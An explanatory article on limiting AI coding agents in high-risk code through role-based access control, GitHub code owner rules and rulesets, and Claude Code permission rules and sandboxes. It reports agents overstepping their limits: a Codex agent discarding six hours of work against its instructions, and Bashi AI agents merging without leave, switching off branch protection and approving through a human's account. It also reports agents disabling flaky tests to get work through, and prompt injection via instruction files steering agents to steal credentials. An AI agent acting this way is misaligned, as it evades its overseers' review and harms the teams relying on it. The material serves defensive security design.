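# Role-based authorisation and audit logging for AI agents that change high-risk code

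## Roles, permissions and coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses other software to carry out a programming task. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent reads the code, writes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The model produces only text. An agent tool, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot cloud agent, is the product around the model that turns this text into actions. A tool call is an instruction from the model to the agent tool to take an action, such as opening a file or running a command. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes what such an agent can usually access (files, the command line, the network and databases) and the ordinary program code that limits this access, including routines that pause a tool call until a person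 approves it.

The files live in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history. In most teams nobody writes straight into the main version. A developer or an agent edits a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request: a proposed change that waits for checks and review before somebody merges it. According to AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a post on Amazon's cloud security blog, one agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. (AWS sells a coding agent of its own and gives no measurement behind the figure, so it is best read as an illustration.)

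### High-risk code domains

A high-risk code domain is a part of a codebase where a wrong change does serious harm. Typical examples are login, payments, database migrations and deployment. The harm depends little on the size of the edit, since one wrong character in a payment routine can charge every customer twice. Some of the harm is hard to undo. A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a live database, and if it deletes a column, restoring the old code does not restore the data. AWS has a similar category, "security-sensitive or high-blast-radius code", for which it wants a person's approval.

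The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and puts legal duties on the companies that supply and use them. A coding agent does not become a high-risk AI system under the Act merely because it edits payment code.

### The formal scheme

Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to users, so users hold permissions only through their roles. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator changes their role instead of finding and removing each old permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn and lists INCITS 359-2012 as the current standard. The definitions below follow an earlier draft of that standard, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo,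 Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), but use shorter symbols.

- $U$ is the set of users and $R$ the set of roles.
- A permission is a pair $(op, ob)$: an operation, such as "read", and an object, such as a folder. $P$ is the set of these pairs.
- $UA \subseteq U \times R$ records which users hold which roles.
- $PA \subseteq P \times R$ records which roles carry which permissions.
- A session $s$ belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of the roles he or she holds. $A(s)$ is the set of roles active in that session.

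The access check takes a session, an operation and an object, and looks for a single active role that carries the permission:

$$\text{check}(s, op, ob) = \text{true} \iff \exists\, r \in A(s) : ((op, ob), r) \in PA$$

If no such role exists, access is denied. The model has no negative permissions, so activating a second role can only add to what a session may do, which matters a good deal when the session belongs to an agent.

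Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being "for simplicity reasons", but note that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". The formulas don't depend on this choice, so a coding agent can be a member of the user set $U$ if somebody gives it its own account.

An administrator can use two principles to fill in the relations. Least privilege means that a party holds only the permissions it needs for its task. NIST includes it as control AC-6 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. The control covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits coding agents fairly well. Separation of duties, control AC-5 in the same catalogue, divides a sensitive function among different people or roles, so that abuse requires collusion. For code, it means that no single party may both propose and approve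 a sensitive change.

RBAC expresses separation of duties as a pair $(S, n)$, where $S$ is a set of conflicting roles and $n$ is at least 2. No user may hold $n$ or more of them:

$$\forall u \in U : \; |\{\, r \in S : (u, r) \in UA \,\}| < n$$

With $n = 2$, the roles are mutually exclusive. A larger $n$ is less strict. For example, a firm might bar anyone from holding three of the four roles in its purchasing process. A dynamic version lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them at the same time, so the formula counts the members of $A(s)$ that are in $S$. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor and has to close the drawer before changing role.

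Both versions constrain roles rather than individual changes. A senior developer's role usually includes both the "propose" and "approve" permissions, so neither constraint stops her from approving her own pull request. To prevent this, code review needs a rule that the author and approver of each change must differ.

### A shop's repository

An online shop might keep everything in one repository. The folder `docs/` holds help pages, `payments/` the code that charges and refunds customers, `auth/` the login code, and `db/migrations/` the scripts that alter the database. GitHub, which hosts the repository, uses the files in `.github/workflows/` to test the code and put it into production. Other files configure the agents. One of these is `AGENTS.md`, a plain-text file of project instructions that many agent tools load when they start.

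The shop runs three agents, each with its own account and role. Four operations matter for these roles. *Read* means opening a file. *Propose* means putting an edit in a pull request that waits for a person's approval. *Change* means merging an edit once the automated checks pass, with no person involved. *Approve* means signing off on somebody else's pending pull request.

| Path | Documentation agent | Feature agent | Infrastructure agent |
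|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/` | read, propose, change | read, propose | read, propose |
| `payments/` | read | read, propose | none |
| `auth/` | read | read, propose | none |
| `db/migrations/` | none | read | read, propose |
| `.github/workflows/` | none | read | read, propose |
| Agent configuration files | read | read | read |

No agent holds "approve" in any row. That permission belongs to a fourth role, maintainer, which only people hold, and the shop adds a constraint with $n = 2$ between maintainer and each agent role. The bottom row lets only people change the agents' instructions, because an agent that could edit its own instructions, or those of another agent, could loosen the limits on later work.

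Suppose a developer asks the feature agent to record a reason for every refund. The agent edits `payments/refunds.py` and opens a pull request. Its session has one active role, feature, and $PA$ contains $((\text{propose}, \texttt{payments/}), \text{feature})$, so the check returns true and the pull request goes to a maintainer. The database has no column for the reason, so the agent also writes a migration and tries to propose it. This time the check returns false, because $PA$ does not contain $((\text{propose}, \texttt{db/migrations/}), \text{feature})$. The infrastructure agent has to propose the migration in a separate pull request.

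One small feature now needs two agents and two reviews, and somebody has to make sure the migration goes in first. Giving the feature agent the infrastructure role as well would avoid this extra work, but any session with both roles active could then propose changes to both payments and the deployment workflows. A dynamic constraint would prevent the two roles from being active in the same session.

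The table's objects are folders, but an edit in one folder can cause harm in another, and no choice of entries will fix this. If `payments/` relies on a price-rounding function elsewhere in the repository, an edit to that function is a payment change too.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme. Every agent gets one tier: read-only for exploring and reviewing, "scribe" for writing inside listed folders, or "specialist" for coding with command-line access. An agent whose configuration breaks its tier's rules fails at installation. The scheme checks writes against the listed folders only for scribes, presumably because a command line offers so many ways to write a file that checking the editing tool would prove little. The agent for Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, has command-line access, and its prompt forbids it to change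 certain Git settings.

A prohibition in a prompt is much weaker than a missing row in $PA$. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of agent tools. One user reported that Codex ran `git reset` and discarded six hours of unsaved refactoring, although the project's `AGENTS.md` prohibited Git commands. A single complaint gives no failure rate, but it illustrates why an entry in the shop's table is useful only if a program enforces it.

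### Why agents strain the scheme

The shop gave each agent its own account, but many teams do not. An agent tool that a developer starts from her own terminal ordinarily runs under her account and uses her saved logins, so every system it touches treats the two as one user. $UA$ then has entries for her but none for the agent, so the check tests her roles, and the constraint that keeps agents out of the maintainer role never applies. If she is a maintainer, her agent can approve changes to `payments/`. AWS recommends a dedicated credential for the agent, with narrower rights than the developer's own, at least for connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside tools and data.

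Agents also change task within a session. The refund request began as a payment change and became an unplanned database change within minutes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". RBAC offers a partial answer in role activation, which allows a role to be switched on when a task needs it and dropped afterwards. But in the 2001 specification the user activates the role, and the only conditions are that the user holds the role and owns the session. An agent that holds two roles could therefore activate the more powerful one without approval. To prevent this, either somebody else has to control activation, or $UA$ has to limit which roles the agent holds.

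Finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions is difficult. *Aletheia* (2026) points out that removing a permission to read files may have no effect if another permission still covers the same folder, and that removing access that a shared tool relies on may break unrelated work.

Giving an agent too much access is also riskier than giving it to a person because agents work faster. An agent can repeat the same flawed pattern across several repositories before anybody reads the first pull request. People work more slowly and stop to question what they are doing, which helps limit the damage. An agent can also go beyond its task without being attacked. AWS notes that an agent with a bug to fix may also refactor the surrounding code or disable an unreliable test.

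The last difficulty, prompt injection, is the hardest to fit into the formulas. In this attack, text that an agent reads, such as a bug report, a web page or the description of a third-party software package, redirects the agent. *Aletheia* gives an example that uses the repository's own instruction files. A developer asks for a change to one function and a test run, but a malicious rule in the file tells the agent to first read the local credentials or upload project files to an outside server. If the agent's role permits those operations, the check returns true, because its inputs are a session, an operation and an object, and none of them shows where the instruction came from. RBAC can still limit the damage. Even if a web page misleads the shop's documentation agent, the agent cannot propose a change to `auth/`.

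Official guidance on AI agents is still being developed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI) is a project to adapt the control catalogue, with separate guidance planned for single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, the project's page had a discussion outline for predictive AI but no draft for either kind of agent system.

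Engineers are choosing for themselves where to limit what a coding agent can do, and they favour four places. The first is the repository, where the host can block a change to `payments/`, for example, from being merged until a code owner (a person or team responsible for that path) has reviewed it. The second is the machine where the agent runs, where permission rules allow a tool call, block it or require a person's approval, and an operating-system sandbox restricts the files and network the agent can reach. The third is the agent's own identity, which lets every system apply the agent's roles instead of the developer's, including any authority delegated by a person or another agent. The fourth is an independent gate, a separate program outside the agent's control that ensures that different parties propose, approve and carry out a change. Researchers have tested one such design with four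 roles.

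## Limits at the repository: branches, code owners and required review

A bad change that an agent makes to `payments/` on its own branch can harm customers only once somebody merges it into `main`, the version that the shop deploys. On one view, agents can therefore propose any change, as long as the right person must approve it before it enters a protected part of the code.

The main argument for setting limits at the repository is that one set of rules covers every agent tool. Developers may run Claude Code in a terminal, use Cursor or assign tasks to Copilot on GitHub's servers, but all their work reaches the repository as commits in a pull request. GitHub checks the changed files against the repository's rules, whichever tool made the changes. If the team adopts another agent tool, nobody has to write a new policy for it. GitHub advises large companies to put agent-written code through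 the same checks, scans and reviews as other code.

The gate also works when an agent ignores its instructions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji and two engineers work with many Claude Code sessions. In August, a session told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text that a later session might not read. Enforced branch rules worked much better. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into `main`, excluding those by a dependency-update bot, had an approval from a second account and a passing test on the exact revision merged.

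A merge gate would also let one agent build the refund feature instead of two. The agent can put the payment edit and the migration in the same pull request, and GitHub blocks the merge until an owner of each folder approves.

### One task through Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, runs on remote machines rather than on a developer's laptop. Its limits are a good example of restricting an agent at the repository. The details below follow GitHub's documentation as of October 2026.

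Suppose a developer assigns the refund request to Copilot. According to GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also strips hidden text, such as HTML comments, from what users write, which removes one route for prompt injection. An injection can still arrive in visible text, such as a customer's complaint that a colleague pastes into the issue.

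GitHub then creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and the agent can push only to that branch. If the developer had mentioned `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent could have pushed to that pull request's branch instead. The agent cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly. Before it finishes, it scans its code for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, checks new dependencies against a list of known problems, and has Copilot code review examine the changes. Its signed commits name Copilot as author and the developer as co-author.

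The result is a draft pull request, which the agent cannot mark as ready for review, approve or merge. GitHub does not automatically ask code owners to review drafts, so the payments team is not asked to review it until a person marks it as ready.

GitHub also does not count the requesting developer's approval of a Copilot pull request toward the required number, so a second person has to approve it, as separation of duties requires. When Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub treats the person who set up the automation as the requester. This restriction applies only in repositories that require approvals. In other repositories, a developer with write access can review and merge the work she requested from the agent.

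GitHub can apply this rule because it records who started the task. If the shop runs its own agent under a separate account, GitHub records the agent as the author, so the developer who requested the work can also approve it.

By default, no workflow in `.github/workflows/` runs on the agent's changes until somebody with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". A workflow may hold passwords or have permission to change the repository, and GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to edits in that folder before they click. This control is weaker than the approval rule, since the requester has write access and can presumably click the button herself.

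### The code owner file

A file named `CODEOWNERS` pairs path patterns with the people or teams responsible for them. The shop keeps its copy in `.github/`:

```
# Everything without a more specific line below
*                 @shop/maintainers

# High-risk code
/payments/        @shop/payments
/auth/            @shop/security
/db/migrations/   @shop/database

# Files that steer agents, in any folder
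AGENTS.md         @shop/platform
CLAUDE.md         @shop/platform
GEMINI.md         @shop/platform
SKILL.md          @shop/platform
mcp.json          @shop/platform
.mcp.json         @shop/platform

# Workflows, Copilot's instructions and this file
/.github/         @shop/platform
```

Every team in the file contains only people and needs write access to the repository. A pattern that starts with a slash matches only from the top of the repository, so `/payments/` covers that folder and everything below it. A bare file name such as `AGENTS.md` matches in any folder.

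If several lines in `CODEOWNERS` match a file, the last one applies. The file `payments/AGENTS.md` matches the lines for `*`, `/payments/` and `AGENTS.md`, in that order, so it belongs to the platform team, and the payments team's approval alone is not enough. If the `/payments/` line came last, the payments team could approve new agent instructions in its own folder. Putting the lines for agent files and `.github/` last is therefore safest.

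GitHub's *About code owners* lists several ways a CODEOWNERS file can fail without stopping anybody's work. Paths are case-sensitive. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team does not exist or lacks write access. A typo in the payments team's name could leave `payments/` without an owner. GitHub highlights syntax errors, but somebody has to open the file to see them.

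GitHub reads the code owner file from the branch that will receive the merge, so an agent that deletes the `/payments/` line in a pull request does not remove the owners' review from that pull request. If the deletion were merged, though, later pull requests could avoid that review. The code owner file therefore needs an owner too, which the `/.github/` line provides.

The list includes the agent files because one changed instruction can affect every later session. GitHub recommends human review for changes to instruction files, skill files (reusable instructions for particular kinds of task) and MCP configuration. The `/.github/` line also covers `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, the workflow that prepares Copilot's environment before Copilot starts work. Different agent tools load different instruction files, so the shop protects all the common ones.

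### The rules on `main`

By itself, the code owner file only sends out review requests. The setting that makes an owner's approval compulsory is "Require review from Code Owners", which an administrator turns on in a branch protection rule or a ruleset (a named group of rules for chosen branches). The shop's ruleset for `main` draws on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*:

| Rule | Shop's setting | What could happen without it |
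|---|---|---|
| Require a pull request | On, with one approval | An agent with write access pushes straight to `main` |
| Require review from Code Owners | On | Any second person with write access approves a payment change |
| Dismiss stale approvals | On | An agent adds code after the approval |
| Require approval of the most recent push | On | A reviewer adds code and then approves it |
| Require status checks | On, from one named app | An agent with write access marks a failed test as passed |
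| Block force pushes | On | Somebody overwrites the history of `main` |
| Bypass list | Empty | Anyone on the list skips the rules |

A status check is a test result attached to a revision. By default, any person or program with write access can set one. If the repository's rules name the app that must supply the result, results from other sources don't count.

When a line in the code owner file has two owners, approval from either is enough. Repeating the pattern on a second line does not make both approvals necessary, because only the last matching line applies. If the shop wants both the security team and the maintainers to approve login changes, it needs a separate rule called "Required reviewers", which can list up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and number of approvals.

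These settings are stricter than the shop's role table in some ways and looser in others. They are stricter in that the ruleset requires an approval for every pull request, while the table let the documentation agent merge help pages without a person. To restore that permission, the shop would have to set the general number of required approvals to zero, leave `docs/` without an owner, and use "Required reviewers" for everything else.

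The limits on who may propose a change are looser. The table barred the feature agent from proposing migrations, but code owner rules apply regardless of who wrote the change. For private and internal repositories on its Team plan, GitHub offers a push rule that rejects any commit touching listed paths, on any branch, unless the sender is on the rule's bypass list. The shop could list `db/migrations/` and exempt the database team and the infrastructure agent. Someone who trusts the merge gate would probably skip this rule, because an unapproved migration on a branch doesn't change any database.

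### How teams review agents' pull requests

Data from public repositories suggest that many agent changes to sensitive files merge without a recorded comment from anyone but the author. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) analysed 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). The AIDev dataset supplied 21,855 pull requests by agents, and the MOSAIC-3M dataset supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people.

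They classified files by path and looked for pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure, meaning workflows, container settings and server setup scripts. These mixed pull requests made up 4.48% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of people's. Another 4.43% in AIDev and 5.29% in MOSAIC-3M changed only infrastructure, so 9 to 10% of merged agent pull requests touched infrastructure in total. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports that 8,031 of 33,596 agent pull requests, about 24%, changed a YAML file. GitHub's workflow files use this format, but so do many other files, so 24% is best read as an upper limit.

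Soualhi and Suleiman studied review by pairing mixed pull requests with application-only ones that changed a similar number of application files. They paired agents' pull requests only with others from the same agent tool. They counted a merge as silent if nobody but the author had commented on or reviewed the pull request, ignoring automated messages.

| Who wrote the pull requests | Pairs | Silent merges, application only | Silent merges, mixed |
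|---|---|---|---|
| People (MOSAIC-3M) | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents (MOSAIC-3M) | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents (AIDev) | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Agents' mixed pull requests were merged silently at more than twice the rate of people's, usually within about half an hour. The gap also appeared among outside contributors without write access, where 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review and only 63.6% of agents' did, so it probably isn't explained just by maintainers merging their own agents' work. It is less clear whether reviewers are more or less careful with agents when a pull request touches infrastructure, because the two datasets give opposite results and the MOSAIC-3M result is based on 80 pairs.

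Silent merges matter most when the pull request edits a workflow. Soualhi and Suleiman point out that a passing test result gives no independent assurance if the same pull request changed the workflow that produced it.

Other counts show a smaller gap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averaged across projects so that a few very busy repositories would not dominate the result, and found that 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's merged with no human review. It also found that reviews of agents' work were less independent and involved less discussion between people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71.08% of agent pull requests had a review, but agents were the only reviewers in 57.63% of those.

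These figures need some caution because a maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a comment. Soualhi and Suleiman's data are also more than a year old and come from open-source projects, and in AIDev the file lists are missing for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring code owner review for infrastructure paths and disallowing automatic merging there. That seems sensible, but they compared authors with and without write access rather than repositories with and without such rules. Their study is evidence that review is often missing, but it did not test whether code owner rules would fix that. Manji's 263 merges are more direct evidence that enforcement works, though they cover only two weeks at one company and the data come from the person who directed many of the agents.

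### Who can change the rules

Most of GitHub's protections are defaults that administrators can loosen. A repository administrator can turn off Copilot's security checks or let workflows run on its changes without a person's approval. GitHub introduced the workflow option in March 2026 because waiting for a person slows the agent's feedback (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that the option may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. It advises company-wide owners to talk to repository administrators about the setting in advance, which sounds more like persuasion than control. Administrators can also let Copilot's own approval count toward the required number for file paths they choose (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). That option is off by default, and whether a model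 should approve changes at all is disputed.

An agent running under an administrator's account can also loosen the rules. At Bashi AI, many agent sessions used the technical lead's account, which could change branch protection. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency security fix that began the next day, agents' scripts switched off enforcement for administrators before each merge and switched it back on afterwards. In the five days from 28 September, 17 merges entered protected branches without prior approval. Manji found that agents had issued every protection change recorded in the saved session transcripts.

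Even with enforcement on, an approval did not always mean that a person had made the decision. Of the 263 merges in October, 71 had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through the lead's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead, and Manji kept no record of which decisions were his own. He proposes separate accounts for agents, a code owner file that lists only people, and a rule that only people can change branch protection. The shop's setup is similar, although Bashi AI had not yet tried it.

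The rules also apply only to the branches they cover. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI had a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the one below, with only the bottom one aimed at `main`. It merged the upper seven, each into the branch below, in 58 seconds. Six of those merges happened before tests on the updated code had started, and nothing blocked them because the working branches were unprotected. `main` was protected, so GitHub dismissed the old approval, and the combined change was merged only after an engineer had approved it and the test had passed. But that one approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the record cannot show how closely the engineer read them.

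### Paths and risk

Path rules rely on a file's location to show how dangerous an edit is. Location is often a good guide, but the price-rounding function that `payments/` uses is elsewhere in the repository. If it is in `shared/money.py`, only the `*` line matches, so a maintainer reviews the edit and the payments team isn't notified. The shop could add a line that assigns the file to the payments team, but somebody would have to know about the dependency and remember to update the line when the code moves. Updating an outside payment library raises the same problem, because the edit may be one line in a dependency list in the repository's top-level directory.

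Soualhi and Suleiman's study has the same limitation because it also classifies files by path. It would count a change to the rounding function as ordinary application code.

A path can also make a change look riskier than it is. Correcting a comment's spelling in `payments/` has to wait for an owner, just like changing the amount charged. AWS warns that sending every change to a person leads to "consent fatigue", in which reviewers approve by reflex. Widening the protected paths to catch more indirect changes would make this fatigue worse.

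A partial remedy is to test what the code does, wherever the edit was made. The shop could require a set of payment tests on every pull request, including those that never touch `payments/`. A test that refunds an order and checks the amount to the penny would catch many rounding errors. The tests would miss cases nobody thought to cover, and they would need their own line in the code owner file, since otherwise an agent could weaken them in the same pull request.

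### Before the merge

Repository rules protect least against harm that happens while the agent is working. Perfect branch rules would not have helped the Codex user who lost six hours of unsaved refactoring, because the work disappeared before it reached a pull request. The rules also do little to limit what an agent reads. The shop's table gives the documentation agent no right to read migrations, but the agent's copy of the repository includes them, and code owner rules don't hide them.

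A pull request contains only the edits that an agent committed, so a reviewer could read every line of the refund change and still not learn that the same session had copied a database password to an outside server. GitHub also uses a firewall to restrict Copilot cloud agent's internet access. AWS wants controls both while the agent writes and after it commits, because it considers neither sufficient alone.

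## Limits on the machine where the agent runs: permission rules and sandboxes

Limits on the machine where the agent runs can stop a harmful action before it happens. A review at merge comes too late to prevent harm the agent does while it is working.

These limits matter most on a developer's own laptop, where an agent usually runs commands with that developer's full permissions. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, treats the main threat as prompt injection, in which hostile text steers the agent. That text can come from a cloned repository, a pull request, the project's Git history, an instruction file or the reply of an MCP server (a program that gives the agent outside tools or data).

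Local limits are either permission rules, which the agent tool checks before it carries out a tool call, or sandboxes, which the operating system enforces while a command runs.

### How Claude Code checks a tool call

Anthropic's Claude Code has one of the more detailed permission systems. The description below is based on the company's autumn 2026 documentation.

A rule names a tool and, in brackets, the uses it covers. `Edit(...)` covers changes to files whose paths match a pattern. `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`, Bash being the tool that runs shell commands. Every rule is in a deny, ask or allow list, and Claude Code checks the lists in that order for each call $c$:

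$$
\text{decide}(c) =
\begin{cases}
\text{block} & \text{if a deny rule matches } c \\
\text{ask a person} & \text{otherwise, if an ask rule matches } c \\
\text{run} & \text{otherwise, if an allow rule matches } c \\
\text{follow the permission mode} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The first matching rule decides, however specific the other rules are. If a deny rule covers every AWS command, an allow rule for one harmless AWS command has no effect. An administrator can therefore deny a command and be fairly sure that no rule added later will allow it. In GitHub's code owner file, by contrast, a later line overrides an earlier one, and the formal RBAC model has no negative permissions.

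One line can chain several commands. A deny or ask rule applies if any command matches, and the line runs without a prompt only if every command has permission.

When no rule matches, the result depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks a person before it edits a file or runs most commands, but it reads project files and runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking. Another mode refuses whatever Manual mode would ask about. In auto mode, a separate classifier model decides instead of the person. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine where the agent can do no damage.

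The model writes a request, and Claude Code, an ordinary program, checks it against the rules without the model's involvement. A line in `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's instruction file, can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. Prompt injection, for example from a malicious web page, may also lead the model to request a forbidden edit, but the deny rule still blocks the edit. Any of Bashi AI's text-only corrections that concerned a particular file or command could have been a deny rule.

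### Path patterns

File patterns use the syntax of `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out of a repository. A single `*` matches within one folder or file name, and `**` matches across folders. A pattern that starts with `//` matches from the root of the file system, and one that starts with `~/` matches from the user's home folder. A pattern that starts with a single `/` matches from a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule.

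That last convention is easy to get wrong. A developer who puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in the deny list of her personal settings blocks a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps its own files, but leaves the one in her project readable. Claude Code also accepts the rule `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against a file, because only `Edit` rules govern changes to particular paths. In both cases, as with a misspelt team name in the code owner file, work continues as normal while the files stay unprotected.

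Symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, could also let an agent bypass a path rule, so Claude Code checks both the link and its target. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does.

### Rules for the feature agent

The shop can turn the feature agent's column of its role table into permission rules. Suppose the agent has its own Linux virtual machine, with the repository at `/work/shop`. The shop could install these settings there:

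```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "allow": [
      "Edit(//work/shop/docs/**)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/payments/**)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/auth/**)",
      "Bash(pytest *)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Edit(//work/shop/db/migrations/**)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/.github/**)",
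      "Edit(//work/shop/**/.claude/**)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/AGENTS.md)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/CLAUDE.md)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/GEMINI.md)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/SKILL.md)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/mcp.json)",
      "Edit(//work/shop/**/.mcp.json)",
      "Read(//work/shop/**/.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

`pytest` runs the project's Python tests, and `.env` files commonly hold passwords. A developer now asks for the refund feature again, with Claude Code in Manual mode:

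| Request from the model | First match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `payments/refunds.py` | Allow, `payments/` | Claude Code makes the edit without asking |
| Create `db/migrations/0042_refund_reason.sql` | Deny, `db/migrations/` | Claude Code refuses, and the infrastructure agent has to propose the migration |
| Run `git push` | Ask, `git push` | Claude Code waits for a person's answer |

The first two results match the formal check on the shop's role table. GitHub's code owner rules could not have produced the second.

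An edit to the price-rounding function in `shared/money.py` matches no permission rule, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks a person to approve it. That person still has to know why the file matters.

To keep the documentation agent from reading migrations, the shop could add a `Read` deny rule for the migrations folder to the agent's settings. Claude Code's own file tools would then be unable to open the files.

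### Settings that the organisation controls

These rules are kept in a settings file, and each file covers a machine, a person or a project. If the shop committed one file to the repository for everybody, all three agents would get the same limits, and the infrastructure agent could no longer write migrations. The shop therefore needs separate settings for each role, and giving each agent its own virtual machine is a clean way to do that.

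Anthropic ranks the sources of settings in a fixed order. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys, come first, followed by command-line settings, a developer's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings and her personal settings for all projects. For most settings, the highest-ranked source overrides the others. Permission lists merge instead, so a developer can add her own allow rule but can't cancel a deny rule from any other file.

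Merging settings files still lets developers loosen the policy somewhat. When a developer answers a prompt for a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves a new allow rule in her private project settings. After a month of such answers, the rules in effect may allow much more than the shop's written policy does. The first line of the shop's file, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every settings file except the managed one.

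Managed settings also apply in every folder on the machine, whereas Claude Code reads the shared project file only from the folder where the session starts. A developer who starts a session inside `payments/` therefore doesn't load the rules at the top of the repository.

An organisation can deliver these settings as a file in a system folder, through the software that manages company computers, or from Anthropic's servers. Only the last method reaches sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud. A developer with administrator rights on the machine could presumably edit a file in a system folder.

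A cloned repository can contain its own settings, and a hostile one might include overly broad allow rules. Claude Code doesn't apply a repository's allow rules until the developer accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only restrict the agent.

### Hooks

Some limits are too complicated to write as a pattern. A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at a set moment, and a `PreToolUse` hook runs before each tool call. It can block the call, force a permission prompt or let the call skip the prompt. The shop could write one that forces a prompt if any file in `payments/` imports the file the agent is about to edit. This would catch edits to `shared/money.py` when a file in `payments/` imports it directly, even if nobody had added it to a list.

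In Claude Code, a hook can block a call even if an allow rule matches it. If a hook approves a call, Claude Code still blocks the call if a deny rule matches it, and still prompts if an ask rule does.

Mods, a kind of add-on for Claude Code, are an exception to "deny always wins". A mod can return a decision after the hooks have run. On a machine with no managed settings and no company login, Anthropic lets a mod approve a call that a deny rule refuses. With managed settings, the refusal stands by default. An individual developer's deny rules therefore hold only if none of her installed mods overrides them.

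Progent and AgentSpec, two research systems from 2025, provide similar checks that are not tied to one coding product. Both let a developer write rules that an ordinary program enforces when an agent tries to act. Progent's rules can test the arguments of a tool call as well as its name. An AgentSpec rule combines a triggering event, conditions and an action to take if the conditions hold. Claude Code's rules and hooks together do much the same.

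### Where the rules stop

Claude Code can check only the request. According to Anthropic, deny rules for files cover the built-in file tools, the common file commands that Claude Code recognises, and files to which a command redirects its output, but not every program that a command starts. Rules for commands have a similar gap, because they match the text of the command rather than the program it runs. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form of the command that the model usually writes and is not a security boundary.

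The allow rule for `pytest` leaves a gap in the shop's settings. A test suite is a program, and the agent can edit the tests in `payments/`. If a test writes a file into `db/migrations/`, whether through a mistake or an injected instruction, Claude Code checks only the `pytest` command, which the rule allows. Without the rule, Claude Code would prompt for approval of every run, but the person answering would see the test command and not what the tests do.

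NVIDIA argues that any limit inside the agent tool is incomplete, because coding agents are built to write and run programs. The tool can inspect a call before it runs, but it can't monitor what happens once another program has control.

### What a sandbox adds

An operating system checks every attempt to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox adds restrictions to those checks for one process, and every process it starts inherits them. The restrictions therefore apply whatever form the command takes. If a test tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system blocks the write, just as it would block a direct command to write there.

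Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux to sandbox commands. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, from May 2026, described default read access to nearly the whole computer. Claude Code sends network traffic through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains.

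Anthropic considers both network and file limits necessary. Without network limits, an agent could read a private key and send it out. Without file limits, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Claude Code also merges the paths in permission rules into the sandbox's restrictions. Once the shop turns the sandbox on, its deny rule for `db/migrations/` also stops shell commands, including the test run, from writing there.

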